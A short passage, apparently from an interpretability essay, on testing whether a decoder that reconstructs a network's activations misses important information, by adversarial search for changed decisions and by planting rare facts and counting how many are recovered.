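Researchers can replace the network's activations with the decoder's reconstruction and check whether the network still behaves the same way. This test has the same weakness if they look only at average performance. They can instead search for inputs where the replacement changes an important decision, much as Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combinations of weight pieces. A search can find omissions, but failing to find any doesn't prove that there are none.

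Researchers can also plant rare facts in a network and count how many the decoder finds. If it finds 60 out of 100, it probably also misses many facts that the network learned in ordinary training. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted facts resemble the natural ones, and the facts that matter most may be ones nobody would think to plant.
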